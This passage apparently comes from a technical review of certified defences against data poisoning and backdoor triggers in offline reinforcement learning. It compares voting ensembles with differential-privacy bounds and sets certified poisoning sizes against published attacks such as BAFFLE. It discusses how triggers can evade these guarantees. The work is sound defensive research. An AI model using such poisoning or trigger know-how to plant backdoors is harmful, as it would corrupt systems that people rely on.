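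None of these learners is BC, CQL or IQL. Voting could be combined with any of those three if the actions are discrete, but continuous torques would rarely match closely enough to form a majority.

### Certifying the total reward

A certificate for one action doesn't guarantee a good return, because an attacker may need to change only one critical action. To certify the return, Wu and colleagues' software works out which actions the attacker could cause in each state. It then follows all the resulting episodes and reports the lowest total reward.

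The number of possible episodes grows exponentially with their length, so the researchers stopped at 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout. At these lengths, DQN with single-state voting earned a return of only 4 in Freeway and 2 in Breakout without poisoning, so an attack could remove little reward. The method also requires a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state.

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) avoids these restrictions by using *differential privacy*, a technique developed so that a trained model would reveal very little about any one person's data. A model that barely depends on any one record is also hard to poison. Each training update limits how much one record can change the network, then adds random noise. A related version limits the influence of whole episodes.

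For a given number of changed records, this method provides two numbers, ρ and δ. If some result of training has probability p on one dataset, its probability on the other is at most e^ρ · p + δ. Suppose returns lie between 0 and b. An average return equals the sum, over all levels from 0 to b, of the probability of exceeding each level. Applying the limit at every level gives

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ρ) · (J(clean) − bδ)

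If the clean return is 80, the maximum is 100, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the poisoned return is at least 48.5. Changing more records increases ρ. More noise reduces ρ but usually also lowers the clean return. J is an average over the randomness in training, so an individual policy may do worse than the bound.

Liu and colleagues trained IQL on HalfCheetah with this method. The noise lowered its clean return from 96.5 to 87.0. They then replaced the rewards in some of the 2,000 episodes with random numbers or reversed their signs:

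| Episodes poisoned | Guaranteed return | Return with random rewards | Return with reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.8 | 79.7 | 68.5 |
| 20% | 23.2 | 75.9 | 61.0 |

The true worst case lies between the guarantee and the lower of the two measured returns. The attacks tested changed only rewards and were not designed to defeat this defence, so a better attack could well push the return closer to the guarantee.

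Liu and colleagues also certified individual actions in Atari games. In Freeway, DQN's actions were certified against an average of 58.7 changed episodes under the privacy method, compared with 10.1 under voting, at nearly the same clean return. The privacy method's advantage was much smaller in Breakout, at 7.6 compared with 6.6. C51's average in Freeway was only 37.8 under the privacy method, although its 9.7 under voting was close to DQN's. Liu and colleagues attribute DQN's advantage to its tolerance of noisy training.

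### Certified sizes and real attacks

Most published attacks on offline datasets alter 1 to 10 per cent of the records. Certificates cover only far smaller fractions unless the attacker confines the changes to a limited number of episodes.

| Guarantee | Changes covered | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Voting, best single action in Freeway | About 25 episodes | 0.02% |
| Privacy, average action in Freeway, most noise | 102 episodes | 10.5% |
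| Privacy, average action in Freeway, most noise | 160 records | 0.008% |
| Privacy, half the return in Freeway | 70 episodes | 7.17% |
| Privacy, half the return in Breakout | 75 episodes | 2.05% |
| Privacy, 56% of the return in HalfCheetah | 200 episodes | 10% |

The percentages exaggerate the progress since 2022. Liu and colleagues compare their 7.17 per cent in Freeway with 0.008 per cent for voting, which suggests a nine-hundredfold improvement. But their dataset has only 976 episodes, and 0.008 per cent of that is less than one episode. The older figure must refer to Wu and colleagues' dataset of 121,892 episodes, where it amounts to about 10 episodes. Liu and colleagues' figure amounts to about 70, so the improvement in number of episodes is about sevenfold.

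The number of policies also limits the guarantee from voting. Even if all 50 policies agree, 25 changed votes can produce a tie, however large the dataset is. To guard against poisoning of 1 per cent of Wu and colleagues' Freeway episodes, a user would need to split the data into at least 2,438 parts of about 50 episodes each.

A guarantee against changes to 10 per cent of episodes doesn't cover BAFFLE, which alters 10 per cent of individual records. BAFFLE picks those records at random, so almost every 1,000-step episode would contain about 100 false ones. Liu and colleagues found that the certified number of records is roughly ten times the certified number of episodes. For HalfCheetah, that suggests a guarantee covering about 2,000 of the two million records, or 0.1 per cent, a hundredth of the number BAFFLE alters.

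These methods could more realistically defend against attackers who contribute a few complete episodes. Bühler and Schutera's attack needed only three poisoned demonstrations alongside 320 clean ones. A vote among seven policies that would otherwise all agree could withstand three poisoned policies, but each policy would have only about 46 demonstrations to learn from. The robot's continuous movements would also first have to be converted into discrete choices.

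### Do the guarantees cover triggers?

Like the bound for IQL, the theorems about robust learners concern only the normal task, so they do not rule out a backdoor. Full coverage limits the error for every state and action, but it fails if a trigger adds a feature that is absent from the clean data. The clean data then does not cover that feature's direction, so ξ is zero and the guarantee no longer applies.

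Both published kinds of reward certificate also apply only to the normal task, with no trigger present. The privacy inequality would hold for returns under a trigger too, but to compute a bound from it, the user would need to know the trigger and measure how a clean policy performs when it appears.

Certificates for individual actions are more useful against backdoors because they apply to any observation, including a triggered one. If an attacker adds three episodes, at most three of the 50 policies can learn the backdoor. A lead of seven votes is then enough to guarantee the action that the clean data would have produced. The user doesn't need to recognise the trigger, because the software can check the lead at every step and switch to a safe fallback when it is too small. However, running 50 policies is slower: with the variable window, a Freeway episode took 79 seconds, compared with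 2.5 seconds for a single policy.

Even this guarantee is incomplete, because the trigger may also affect a policy trained on clean data. For example, if the trigger hides an obstacle from the camera, all 50 policies may choose the same wrong action.

Other certificates cover changes to observations. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes several methods that guarantee a policy's action or return when an attacker changes each observation by no more than a set amount. One of them, CROP, uses the gap between the two highest Q-values to calculate how much an observation can change without changing the policy's action. If such a certificate holds for a poisoned policy in a given state, no trigger within the certified limit can change the action there, however the attacker poisoned the data. A bright patch changes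 a few pixels by a large amount, so it may easily exceed that limit.
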